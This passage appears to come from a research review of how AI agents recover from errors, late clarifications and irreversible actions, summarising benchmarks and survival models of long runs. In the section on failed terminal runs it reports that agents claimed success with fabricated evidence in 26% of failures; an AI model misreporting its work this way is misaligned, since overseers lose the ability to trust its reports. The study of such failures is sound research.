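At depth 25, awareness rose from 15.6% to 29.0% and partial credit from 3.9% to 14.3%, but neither version of the model completed any tasks. Both versions started from the same states, so the gap between noticing an error and repairing it does not come from comparing easy cases with hard ones.

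The benefit on other agents' errors was also largest soon after the mistake. On Kimi-K3's errors, ReRail's completion rate was 5.0 points higher than Kimi-K3's at depth 0 but 7.9 points lower at depth 20. On EvoCUA's errors, ReRail's rate was 6.3 points higher than EvoCUA's at depth 0 but 1.5 points lower at depth 20. The result at depth 25 is uncertain, because ReRail's completion rate is higher than EvoCUA's in Hu and colleagues' table but lower in their text.

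Practice at recovering accounts for most of the improvement. When Hu and colleagues trained the same base model on a similar amount of successful, error-free work, its average awareness of its own errors rose only from 19.9% to 23.6%, compared with 35.2% after recovery training. Average completion was 0.3% after training on error-free work and 1.9% after recovery training. The limited benefit for older errors may be partly due to the training set. A state produced no example if the model and its stronger helper couldn't complete the task from it, so the hardest old errors were probably underrepresented.

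Bu and colleagues also varied the recoveries used for training, but they measured recovery depth, the number of steps from the erroneous state to the completion of the task, rather than the age of the error. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 examples. A tenth of these involved correcting an error, except in the comparison with no such examples.

| Longest recovery in the training data | Success after an error |
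|---|---|
| No recovery examples | 12.1% |
| 2 steps | 15.5% |
| 5 steps | 20.7% |
| 7 steps | 21.5% |
| No limit | 22.1% |

Most of the benefit came from recoveries of up to five steps. Raising the limit to seven added only 0.8 points, and removing it added another 0.6. These results don't show how much agents can learn from errors that stay hidden for a long time, because the length of a recovery doesn't indicate the age of the error. An agent that corrects a mistake immediately but needs 20 more steps of ordinary work to finish has a long recovery, while one that corrects a 20-step-old mistake just before the end has a short one. The test cases also contain no errors older than five steps, so they are unlikely to reveal any advantage from training on older ones.

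## Plan commitment, irreversible actions and the remaining step budget

By the time an agent discovers an old error, it has usually acted on it. Some experiments measure the harm from acting too soon without introducing a fault. Researchers leave a detail out of the user's request, or change the request or the files midway, and vary when the agent finds out. In the chair order, the user might add at step 5 or at step 30 that the chairs must be stackable. The agent hasn't made a mistake in either case, but by step 30 it has chosen a supplier and sent the manager a price.

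An agent that receives information late may be unable to undo its work, perhaps because a supplier has taken a non-refundable deposit. Or it may be able to change course but stick to its old plan, which is plan commitment. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) uses "commitment" differently, to mean that an agent's plan relies on facts it hasn't observed. *DeepRewind* (2026), which studies research agents, draws a distinction closer to the one here, between reversing outside actions and revising the agent's own claims and plans. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) proposes a theory of when an agent should give up a plan. Even an agent able and willing to undo its work may run out of steps, so the step budget needs separate tests.

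### Clarifications at five points in a run

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from tasks in three benchmarks and supplied it later. The benchmarks were MCP-Atlas (short tool-use tasks), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs). The missing information was the goal, the source of the input data, a constraint or some background. A typical late message was a request for the result in CSV format.

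To time the message, Gulati and colleagues first measured $B$, the average number of actions an agent took with full instructions. They then sent the message after action $\max(1, \lfloor Bt \rfloor)$, with $t$ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The agents couldn't ask for it earlier. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing information | Cases | Told at start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
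|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
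| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal at 10% of the run was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. That drop was 5 of 18 cases. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal at 90% still raised success by 25 points.

The full results don't support the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Across all kinds of missing information, there are 22 results for clarifications given at 70% and 90%. Success was higher than without the clarification in 12, the same in four and lower in six. The largest drop, 20 points, comes from only five cases.

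Gulati and colleagues explain the declines with a limit on the value of information:

$$VOI_d(t) \le VOI_d(0)\,\big(1 - C_d(t)\big)$$

Here $VOI_d(t)$ is the benefit of receiving information of type $d$ at time $t$, and $C_d(t)$ is the share of actions so far that depend on it. The formula treats those actions as irreversible. If the goal affected every later action, as expected, $C_d$ would be large by the end. But on SWE-Bench Pro, goal information given 90% of the way through a run kept about two-thirds of its value, so by the formula no more than about a third of the actions could have depended on it. A simpler explanation is that the agents could undo earlier actions by rewriting their code.

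The short MCP-Atlas tasks leave little time for such changes. In a seven-action run, a message at 90% comes after the sixth action. In a task where agents assumed the wrong file format, all the models had finished by the 90% point. Gulati and colleagues call $B$ an action budget but don't specify whether it also limits the run. If it does, the late messages left agents very few steps, which could explain the decline. The SWE-Bench Pro results may also look flatter than they should, because some tasks took only one action with full instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same point.

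Gulati and colleagues also counted wasted actions, meaning actions before the message that didn't appear in the run with full instructions.

| Benchmark | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, share of earlier actions | 0.0% | 9.6% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 21.7% |
| MCP-Atlas, share of earlier actions | 38.4% | 39.7% | 49.2% | 52.6% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, number of actions | 0.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

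The shares understate how quickly the waste grows, because more actions come before a later message. In a 30-action task with TheAgentCompany's rates, waste would rise from about one action at 30% to about six at 90%. But the measure is an upper limit on waste, since an agent that explores a database to find the right table may learn something useful.

More wasted actions didn't always mean fewer successes. On TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded so rarely even with full instructions that late messages could not lower the success rate much. On SWE-Bench Pro, late messages still helped despite about ten wasted actions. An agent can lose work and still complete the task if it has time to redo that work.

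### Actions that an agent can and cannot undo

Wasted actions differ in how hard they are to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides actions into four classes, which the chair order can illustrate.

| Class | How to undo the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing to undo, because nothing changed | Reading the colleague's note |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Typing a quantity into a cell |
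| Compensable | A further action that makes up for it, at a cost | Emailing the total to the manager |
| Irreversible | No remedy, or one that costs too much | Paying a non-refundable deposit |

Zhai and colleagues use these classes in an algorithm that responds when a user changes the request. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returns to just before that action and keeps the work done up to that point. For example, suppose an agent has found a delivery address and then emailed a manager the total for an order of chairs. If the user then asks for a different number of chairs, the agent can keep the address but must send the manager a correction. A full restart reverses whatever it can and begins again.

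They tested the effect of timing in 8,400 simulated runs, with the content of the change held fixed.

| When the change arrives | Steps discarded by selective rollback | Steps discarded by full restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before any compensable or irreversible action | 0 | 0 |
| Just after the first such action | 0.49 | 5.33 |
| About 90% of the way through | 1.28 | 6.67 |
| After all such actions | 2.10 | 7.67 |

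These runs used a simulated model instead of a real language model, which Zhai and colleagues justify by arguing that the number of steps discarded depends only on the algorithm. The results therefore measure how much work each algorithm loses, but not whether a real model would realise that an email it has sent is now wrong. A real agent's language model has to make that judgement for each action that might conflict. Even the two zeros depend on the simulation. With a real model and only idempotent and reversible tools, a full restart discarded an average of 4.0 steps.

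The experiments with real models always introduced the change immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action, so they don't compare different timings. They do show how much worse an agent does when it learns of the change after it has begun acting. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 3.79 when it knew the final request from the start, 3.07 with selective rollback and 3.17 with a full restart. Selective rollback discarded 0.78 steps per run, while a full restart discarded 11.41.

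If irreversible actions caused this loss of quality, the loss should grow as fewer tools are reversible. The gap between knowing from the start and using selective rollback was 0.19 points when every tool was idempotent or reversible, and 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44 points when 75%, 50% and 25% of tools were. (Zhai and colleagues give the last figure as 0.87 in their text, but the scores in their table differ by 0.44.) The gap was smallest when agents could undo or safely repeat every action, but it didn't keep growing as such tools became rarer.

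The size of rollback's benefit is also uncertain. In the main comparison, agents that received the new request and carried on without undoing anything averaged 2.78, well below the 3.07 for rollback. But averaging the scores across the four levels of reversibility gives 3.09 and 3.13, which are almost the same.

### Changes partway through coding tasks

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested real coding agents by introducing changes at nine points in their work. The agent works up to the chosen point, and the test software saves its history and files. The agent then continues twice from that state, once with the change and once without. The 120 scenarios cover changes to code, tools, running programs, goals and evidence, and every scenario remains solvable after the change. In one, a maintainer adds a safeguard to the same code that the agent is about to repair.

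GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of 17 systems, succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones. A fault cost is measured with the same kind of matched comparison, although the change here isn't an error.

Huang and colleagues set the nine points by counting the $N$ actions in a reference solution that come before the first one whose correctness depends on the change. The $j$-th change arrives after the agent has taken $\lceil jN/10 \rceil$ actions of its own. The schedule therefore controls how many actions the agent has taken when the change arrives, but not how much progress it has made.

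An agent that followed the reference solution would have nothing to redo at any of the nine points, so any extra harm from a late change must come from the agent's departures from that solution, its longer history or some other difference between the points. Even the last change can come quite early in the task. If $N$ is 9, it arrives after only nine actions.

Huang and colleagues plot paired success at each point and, for some systems, report the difference between the last three points and the first three. Paired success requires the agent to succeed both with and without the change, or to finish correctly before the change arrives.

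| System | Average paired success | Late points minus early points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.34% | −20.05 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16.88% | −15.43 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.78% | −11.93 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.30% | −12.53 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.60% | +1.60 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 7.10% | +2.20 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5.30% | +2.97 points |

Late changes greatly reduced success for the four strongest systems. If Astra's success rate at the middle three points matched its overall average, it fell from about 30% at the early points to 10% at the late ones. The gains among the weaker systems could easily be due to chance. At a success rate of 7%, the difference between two groups of 360 runs has a standard error of about 2 percentage points even if the runs are independent, and they may not be, because they reuse the same scenarios. The weaker systems also had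 much lower success rates to begin with, so their rates had less room to fall.

A lower paired rate doesn't necessarily mean that late changes are harder to handle, since it also falls if agents fail more often without the change. Huang and colleagues give the separate success rates only as averages over all nine points.

The token allowance could make both continuations harder when the change comes late, because the same number of tokens may allow fewer steps. Each agent may use one million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) after the change, counting both input and output. An agent that rereads its entire history at every call uses this allowance faster when the history is long. It could make about 50 calls with a 20,000-token history, but only ten with a 100,000-token one.

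### Failure to reconsider the plan

In one group of these scenarios, the agent has a test result or other evidence that describes an earlier version of the files, and it only has to update that evidence before relying on it. No irreversible action prevents this, yet all 17 systems scored zero. However, the scoring is strict, and an agent fails if it doesn't make an approved query between the change and its first edit, even if its final code is correct. In a scikit-learn task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the original tests but failed partly because it hadn't checked the evidence again after editing.

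A control experiment provides better evidence of plan commitment. Huang and colleagues kept the files, tools and token allowance the same for five systems. They first told the agent that something had changed, then also showed it the current state, and finally removed the dialogue from before the change. Together, these three steps raised paired success by 5.98 to 8.71 points. Removing the old dialogue brought the largest single gain in four of the five systems, including 5.50 points for MiniMax-M2.7.

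Irreversible actions can't explain these gains, because the files and everything the agent had already done were the same. The old dialogue may have kept the agent following its earlier plan, or it may have contained outdated facts. Removing it also reduces token use, but this probably isn't the whole explanation, because a larger token allowance helped less than the three kinds of help combined. The five systems reached 7.15 to 11.98% with 16 times the usual allowance and none of the help, compared with 10.89 to 17.54% with all three kinds.

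Deleting an agent's history is not always safe. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) warns against it when the agent's surroundings still contain the mistake. In the chair order, an agent without its history might see 41 in the spreadsheet and have no reason to doubt it.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) describes a way to tell whether an agent has outdated information or has failed to reconsider. The software leaves the environment unchanged but shows the agent a current, old or blank observation. After a set number of actions, it either gives the agent a fresh observation or prompts it to reconsider using the information it already has. If only the fresh observation helps, the agent probably lacked information. If reconsidering is enough, the agent had the information but hadn't used it.

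Agents can also be slow to seek information that would change their plans. In a separate part of the clarification study, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions and warned them that the task might be missing critical information. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of them, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at an average of 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Nothing prevented the models from asking earlier, so the delay came from their own behavior. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%.

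### Ten more rounds or a hint

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the value of having more time with that of knowing what is wrong. Its benchmark, ToolBench-X, plants recoverable faults such as timeouts, renamed fields and conflicting results. Agents normally have ten rounds, with at most one tool call in each. For this comparison, five models attempted 200 tasks. When a model failed, it received either ten more rounds without help or a hint about the fault. The models also attempted the same tasks without faults.

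| Condition | Gain in accuracy over the faulty baseline |
|---|---|
| Ten more rounds | 3.5 to 11.5 points |
| Hint about the fault | 25.5 to 35.5 points |
| No faults | About 35 to 50 points |

GPT-5.4-Mini reached 52.0% with the extra rounds and 84.0% with the hint. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 53.5% and 77.5%. Tian and colleagues conclude that failure to diagnose the fault limits agents more than lack of computation does.

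In the extra rounds, each model started the task again, with a record of its failed attempt and instructions to gather fresh evidence. The gain therefore measures the benefit of a second attempt rather than of a larger remaining budget. An agent that was two steps from finishing might have gained much more from continuing.

The two groups also received different prompts. The instructions for agents without a hint allowed only one unguided retry of each failed tool, so extra rounds would help little if a fault needed several retries. The hints could include repair advice as well as a diagnosis, so the gain may not come from diagnosis alone.

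In the full benchmark of 1,106 tasks and 12 models, Tian and colleagues classify 26.7% of failed runs as early abandonment, in which the agent either returned an invalid answer or stopped before it ran out of rounds. In another 48.6%, the agent kept calling tools without making progress. More rounds would not help the first group unless the agents also became more persistent, and the second group would need a better approach.

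### The same fault with different budgets

A literature search found no experiment that holds a fault fixed and varies only the number of steps left. Hu and colleagues, for example, set the same allowance after takeover at every depth. The nearest test is a second control in *SWE-Shift*, which varies tokens rather than steps. Huang and colleagues held the task, the change and the earlier history fixed, and allowed five systems between 500,000 and 16 million tokens after the change.

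| Increase in token allowance | Change in paired success |
|---|---|
| Each doubling from 500,000 to 4 million | +0.79 to +2.67 points |
| 4 million to 8 million | +0.12 to +0.28 points |
| 8 million to 16 million | −0.09 to +0.15 points |

The gains from a larger token budget level off, as they do in the probability model when the chance of repair nears its maximum. But paired success rises if the extra tokens help the agent finish either continuation, so part of the gain may come from ordinary work on the unchanged task. Separate results for the two continuations at each budget would show whether a larger budget reduces the harm done by the change.

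Some repairs need few extra steps. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) examines agents whose models store their numbers at lower precision to save memory. The lower precision raised failed tool calls from 1.45 to 3.64 per run and total calls from 7.3 to 9.4, or about one extra call for each extra failure. At both precision levels, 55% of runs with at least one failed call still succeeded. The benchmark limits each run to ten errors, and the lower-precision agents reached that limit in 46 of 456 runs. The paper projects how a stricter limit would lower the score, but agents might behave differently under one.

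In ordinary desktop and web runs, Duan and colleagues found that agents typically took about one step to recognise the errors they later fixed, while the time from recognition to repair varied more. These figures may understate how many steps repair requires, because an agent that runs out of steps before finishing a repair doesn't count as having recovered.

In the probability model, extra steps help most when few remain, so an experiment should include very small budgets. In the chair order example, an experimenter could restore the state where the order form contains the wrong number, 41, and allow 2, 5, 10 or 20 more steps. Comparison runs that start with the correct number in the form would need the same limits, because an agent with only two steps may fail to submit even a correct order.

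## When errors begin and become unrecoverable in ordinary failed runs

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what went wrong or when the agent had to deal with it. Others have read recordings of ordinary runs and marked where each one went wrong. They often place the error early, well before any visible sign of it. But this doesn't show that early errors do more harm than late ones, because a collection of failed runs leaves out the errors that agents repaired.

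### Three points in a failed run

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied command-line coding agents. They gathered 3,843 completed runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each working in three agent programs. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, where software tests check the final state of the machine. About 71% of the data came from CodeTracer, a public collection of agent runs, and they generated the rest. They kept the 89 tasks that all 21 combinations of model and program had attempted, which left 1,794 runs, 1,184 of them failures.

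Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run and decided the final labels. They marked three points. In one example, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, so it built the whole site in the wrong directory.

| Point | Definition | Website example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that determines the eventual failure | Step 2, when the agent assumes it has entered the repository |
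| Point of no return | The step after which the agent makes no correct repair | Step 6, when it commits to the wrong directory |
| First visible sign | The first observable evidence of the error | Step 23, when a command reports that there is no repository |

The median decisive error came at step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The median point of no return was around step 12. Among runs with a visible sign, the median first sign came around step 16.

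The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return in the same run was one step. In 60.9% of failures, the agent had at least one step in which it could still recover. It had at least three in 43.9% of failures, and more than ten in 239 runs, or about a fifth. These long gaps explain how the median steps for the two events can be five apart when the median gap is one.

The delay of about ten steps between an error and a sign of it is less certain. Zhao and colleagues get it by comparing the median step at which the error occurs (7) with the median step at which a sign appears (16), and the second median leaves out runs with no sign. The typical delay within a run could therefore be shorter or longer.

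The recordings also can't show that a run passed a "point of no return". Zhao and colleagues call these runs only "empirically unrecoverable", meaning that they saw no later recovery, not that recovery was impossible. In the website example, the agent could probably still have moved its files into the repository at step 23. A single recording can't show how often the same agent would have recovered from the same state. Even if it would have recovered in 30% of attempts, annotators who saw only one failed attempt could label the state unrecoverable.

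The point of no return is hard to recognise while a run is in progress. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening parts of 600 runs and judge whether each had already passed it. The model's positive judgments were right 82% of the time. But it found at most 28.8% of the runs that had passed the point, even when it was given the task's requirements, and it flagged fewer than one failure in ten beforehand.

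### Errors in successful runs

Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs, or about 433. Adding the 1,184 failures gives roughly 1,617 runs with an error, of which agents completed about 27%. This is only a rough recovery rate, because the errors in successful runs may have been milder than the decisive errors in failed ones.

Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. Zhao and colleagues recommend that agents limit how long they spend on a repair. But a successful repair ends as soon as it works, while a failed one can continue until the run ends. Failed attempts would therefore be longer even if every extra step had the same chance of success.

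Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in 37% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on acting on a signal than on receiving one.

However, this comparison gives agents in failed runs less time to respond. A response in a failed run counts only if it comes before the point of no return, while a successful run has no such point, so a response at any step counts. The median point of no return comes about four steps before the median first sign of the decisive error, so many of the agents that seem to have ignored a signal may not have received one in time.

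Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after the point of no return. In 24% of failed runs, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after that point. Agents claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs, usually starting at or after the point of no return.

### First mistakes in three kinds of work

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,518 runs: 1,851 terminal tasks, 565 software repairs and 102 bioinformatics analyses. They counted a step as an error if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from a solution. Two annotators independently looked for the first error in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two annotators' agreement on the step was 0.73 on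 Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

This label differs from Zhao and colleagues' decisive error, which annotators chose in hindsight as the cause of the failure. A first mistake can also occur in a run that succeeds, so Rahman and colleagues could calculate a recovery rate. Agents completed the task in 30.5% of runs with a first mistake. In 38.5%, they never acknowledged the mistake in their written reasoning, based on a language model's classification of that reasoning. Rahman and colleagues call these results "directional" because the samples were smaller than those for their other findings.

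Recovery rates varied widely between kinds of work, which the overall rate doesn't show. After a first mistake, agents completed 72% of software repairs but only 19% of terminal tasks, which make up most of the sample. Yet they overlooked 76% of their mistakes in software repair and usually noticed them in terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues suggest that failing tests and error messages help agents fix software even when they don't recognise the original mistake.

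In both software repair and terminal tasks, agents recovered about as often whether or not they noticed the mistake. In software repair, they recovered in 76% of runs either way. In terminal tasks, they recovered in 18% of the runs where they noticed it and 16% of those where they didn't. But in the replayed desktop runs, Hu and colleagues found that agents succeeded somewhat more often when they recognised the error, though most of those runs still failed.

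The timing of the first mistake also varied. The table shows medians for the failed runs in the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built from their data.

| Kind of work | Failed runs | First mistake | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 306 | Step 14 | 23 steps |
| Terminal tasks | 541 | Step 7 | 24 steps |
| Bioinformatics | 38 | Step 2.5 | 9.5 steps |

Errors in failed runs don't always begin early. Dividing the first median by the second puts the typical error about 60% of the way through a software repair, but less than a third of the way through the other two kinds of task. The median of step 7 in terminal tasks matches the one from Zhao and colleagues, but doesn't independently confirm it, because both teams used runs from CodeTracer.

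These medians also leave out failures with no clear starting point. In 588 of the 2,518 runs (about 43% of all failures), the agent failed but the annotators could not locate a single decisive mistake.

### Failed runs with several agents

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which also contains the three-state model, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed multi-agent runs. Following a written protocol, Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure. Nobody checked a sample of Claude's records, but people had already marked a decisive step in 88 of the runs.

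In those 88 runs, the median fault began 18% of the way through. Claude's label was earlier than the human one in 37 runs, the same in 40 and later in 11. Different definitions explain at least part of this disagreement. Claude looked for the point where something first went wrong, while the human annotators looked for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. If an agent's opening plan contains a wrong assumption and the agent acts on it ten steps later, Claude might mark the plan and a person might mark the action.

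An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. Evidence against the error appeared before the final failure in 68 runs (72%), but agents acted on it in only seven of them. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by changing the plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the fault.

The sampling method almost guarantees that last result. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs and recorded a fault that led to the failure, which excluded any fault the agents had fully repaired. In most of the 11 runs where Claude's label was at a later point in the run than the human label, people had marked a real error that the agents later fixed.

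The recorded fault may not have caused every failure, either. In 55% of the 29 runs by Magentic-One, one of the systems studied, the software around the agents supplied a final answer that no agent had written. In nearly all of these runs, the model provider's content filter had just stopped the run.

### Why early errors stand out in failed runs

We should expect an early median even if every step is equally dangerous. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of containing an error that ruins the run. The chance of at least one such error in the first seven steps is $1 - 0.9^7$, or 52%, so the median first error comes at step 7, as in the terminal tasks. The average would be step 10, not far from the 11.9 that Zhao and colleagues report. In this example, the first error tends to come early because it is the first of several possible errors, not because early errors are more harmful.

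Annotators who look for the earliest cause add to this tendency, because when a late mistake follows from an early one, they mark the early one. A language model classified each mistake in Rahman and colleagues' collection as either a new error or a consequence of an older one. New errors made up 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third.

An early error can also affect more of the run. In the 40-step chair order, a wrong number at step 5 can affect 35 later steps, while one at step 38 can affect only two. The agent also has more chances to repair the early error, but a sample of failed runs excludes those that succeeded because of a repair.

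Suppose 400 runs each contain one error, which occurs early in 300 runs and late in 100. Agents repair 60% of the early errors and 20% of the late ones, and every run with a repaired error succeeds.

| | Early errors | Late errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 300 | 100 |
| Repaired, so the run succeeds | 180 | 20 |
| Not repaired, so the run fails | 120 | 80 |
| Share that ruin the run | 40% | 80% |

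Early errors appear in 60% of the 200 failed runs, but a late error is twice as likely to ruin a run. A researcher who reads only the failed runs may therefore mistakenly conclude that early errors are the greater danger. The failed runs show when unrepaired errors occurred, but calculating how often errors go unrepaired also requires the 200 successful runs.

Zhao and colleagues found errors in successful runs, as did Rahman and colleagues, but both report the timing of errors only for failed runs. Rahman and colleagues counted 343 runs that succeeded despite a mistake. If they published when the first mistake in each of those runs occurred, we could compare recovery rates after early and late mistakes. The comparison would still have to account for differences between tasks, because software repair tasks had both later first mistakes and a much higher recovery rate.

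Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or never finished, including timeouts. If these were mostly long runs with late errors or long repair attempts, excluding them made errors look earlier and recovery attempts look shorter.

### Restarting agents to check the labels

Restarting an agent from different steps of a failed run can show whether a labelled error really reduced its chance of success. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with 47 failed runs of a coding agent. At each step they tested, they let the agent continue many times and counted the successes. They call the resulting probability the prefix value:

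$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ B - t \text{ steps left})$$

Here $h_t$ is the history after $t$ steps and $B$ is the step budget. The drop in $V$ at step $t$ is $V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$. Lim and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in phone tasks, but only around one labelled error in each run.

Shen and colleagues define the point of no return as the first step from which the agent's chance of success stays at or below 15%, with 95% confidence. For example, if all 24 restarts from a step fail, the upper limit on the chance of success is about 10%, so the step meets the threshold. This definition depends on repeated attempts from the same state, unlike the label in *Failure as a Process*.

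Four language models marked the first mistake in each run, using Rahman and colleagues' definition of an error. For 66% of the models' 162 labels, the agent's measured success rate didn't fall at the marked step, and only 7 labels identified the step with the largest drop. A human annotator also labelled some of these runs. Shen and colleagues could test 10 of the annotator's labels, and for 5 of them the success rate didn't fall at the marked step.

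With 16 restarts on each side of a label, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, so these tests could easily miss a real drop of 10 points. Drops of 20 points or more should have been easier to find, but only 4 of the 95 distinct steps tested showed one.

The point of no return also seems to come later than *Failure as a Process* suggests. In Shen and colleagues' runs, 45 of the 162 labels fell after the largest drop but no later than the point of no return, which would be unlikely if the drop and the point of no return were usually one step apart. Shen and colleagues tested many runs only at every fifth or tenth step and needed repeated failures to place the point of no return, which accounts for some of the gap.

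Some runs had almost no chance of success from the start, so no later error could have reduced their chances much. Before choosing runs to study, Shen and colleagues had the agent attempt 150 tasks eight times each. It failed every attempt at 28 of them, and these tasks account for nearly 60% of its failed runs. Shen and colleagues excluded these tasks. Zhao and colleagues did not filter their failures this way, and they attribute 32.8% of decisive errors to a lack of knowledge or ability. In such runs, the step labeled as the decisive error may be where the agent's inability first became visible, and correcting it might not have saved the run.

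Earlier replay experiments also conflict with a typical recovery window of one step. GPT 5.5 completed about a quarter of its desktop cases 20 steps after the root cause, though there were few cases and it had a new step budget. In the phone tasks, the error ruined only about a sixth of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. That share should have been larger if two-fifths of ordinary errors were immediately fatal, as the labels in *Failure as a Process* imply. But Lim and colleagues kept only recoverable errors, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

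The two kinds of study differ less on how long errors stay hidden. The delay is roughly ten steps in terminal tasks and a median of 17 in desktop tasks, and either is long enough for an agent to build a good deal of work on the error. Rahman and colleagues also found that about 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

The early errors in failed runs don't by themselves support the phone experiment's finding that early errors reduced success more than late ones. The recordings show how often errors occur at each stage, while the phone experiment measured how much each error reduced success, so either result could hold without the other.

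The difference between a labelled error and a measured loss affects when an agent should abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues calculated the effect of using the remaining steps for a new attempt. Restarting when the measured chance of success fell far enough below that of a new attempt raised expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a language model had labelled as the first mistake lowered success by 3 to 8 points.

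## What the timing results imply for errors compounding over long runs

The injection and replay experiments follow one fault at a time, but a long run may contain several. Its chance of success depends on both how often faults occur and how often the agent repairs them. The simplest model of a run leaves out repair. If each of $N$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, and any error ruins the task, the run succeeds with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.99$, this falls below one half at 69 steps.

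Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model completes with a given success rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the task that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693, although the gain looks small on a test of single steps. The formula is only an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. In the replay experiments, agents finish some tasks after an error, which contradicts the second assumption.

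### A constant or falling chance of failure

In survival analysis, the hazard is the chance of failing at the next step, given survival so far. In the $p^N$ model the hazard is always $1 - p$. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that real agents behave roughly this way. He used results on research and engineering tasks that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had timed with human experts. A constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need fitted the results well. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

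Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, later withdrew the proposal. A reanalysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that the hazard probably falls with task length. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which has one extra parameter, $\kappa$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $T$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The hazard is constant when $\kappa = 1$ and falls over time when $\kappa$ is smaller. According to *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost, Hamilton's estimates of $\kappa$ were about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans.

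*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* describes an alternative to a constant hazard that fits the data about as well. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, so the agent succeeds with probability $T/(T+t)$. Under this model, a long task is hard as a whole, not because it gives the agent many chances to fail.

| Account | Success at a quarter of $T$ | At $T$ | At four times $T$ |
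|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Falling hazard, $\kappa = 0.75$ | 78% | 50% | 14% |
| Difficulty rating | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The three accounts differ little on short tasks, so telling them apart requires results on tasks well beyond the 50% point, where successes are rare.

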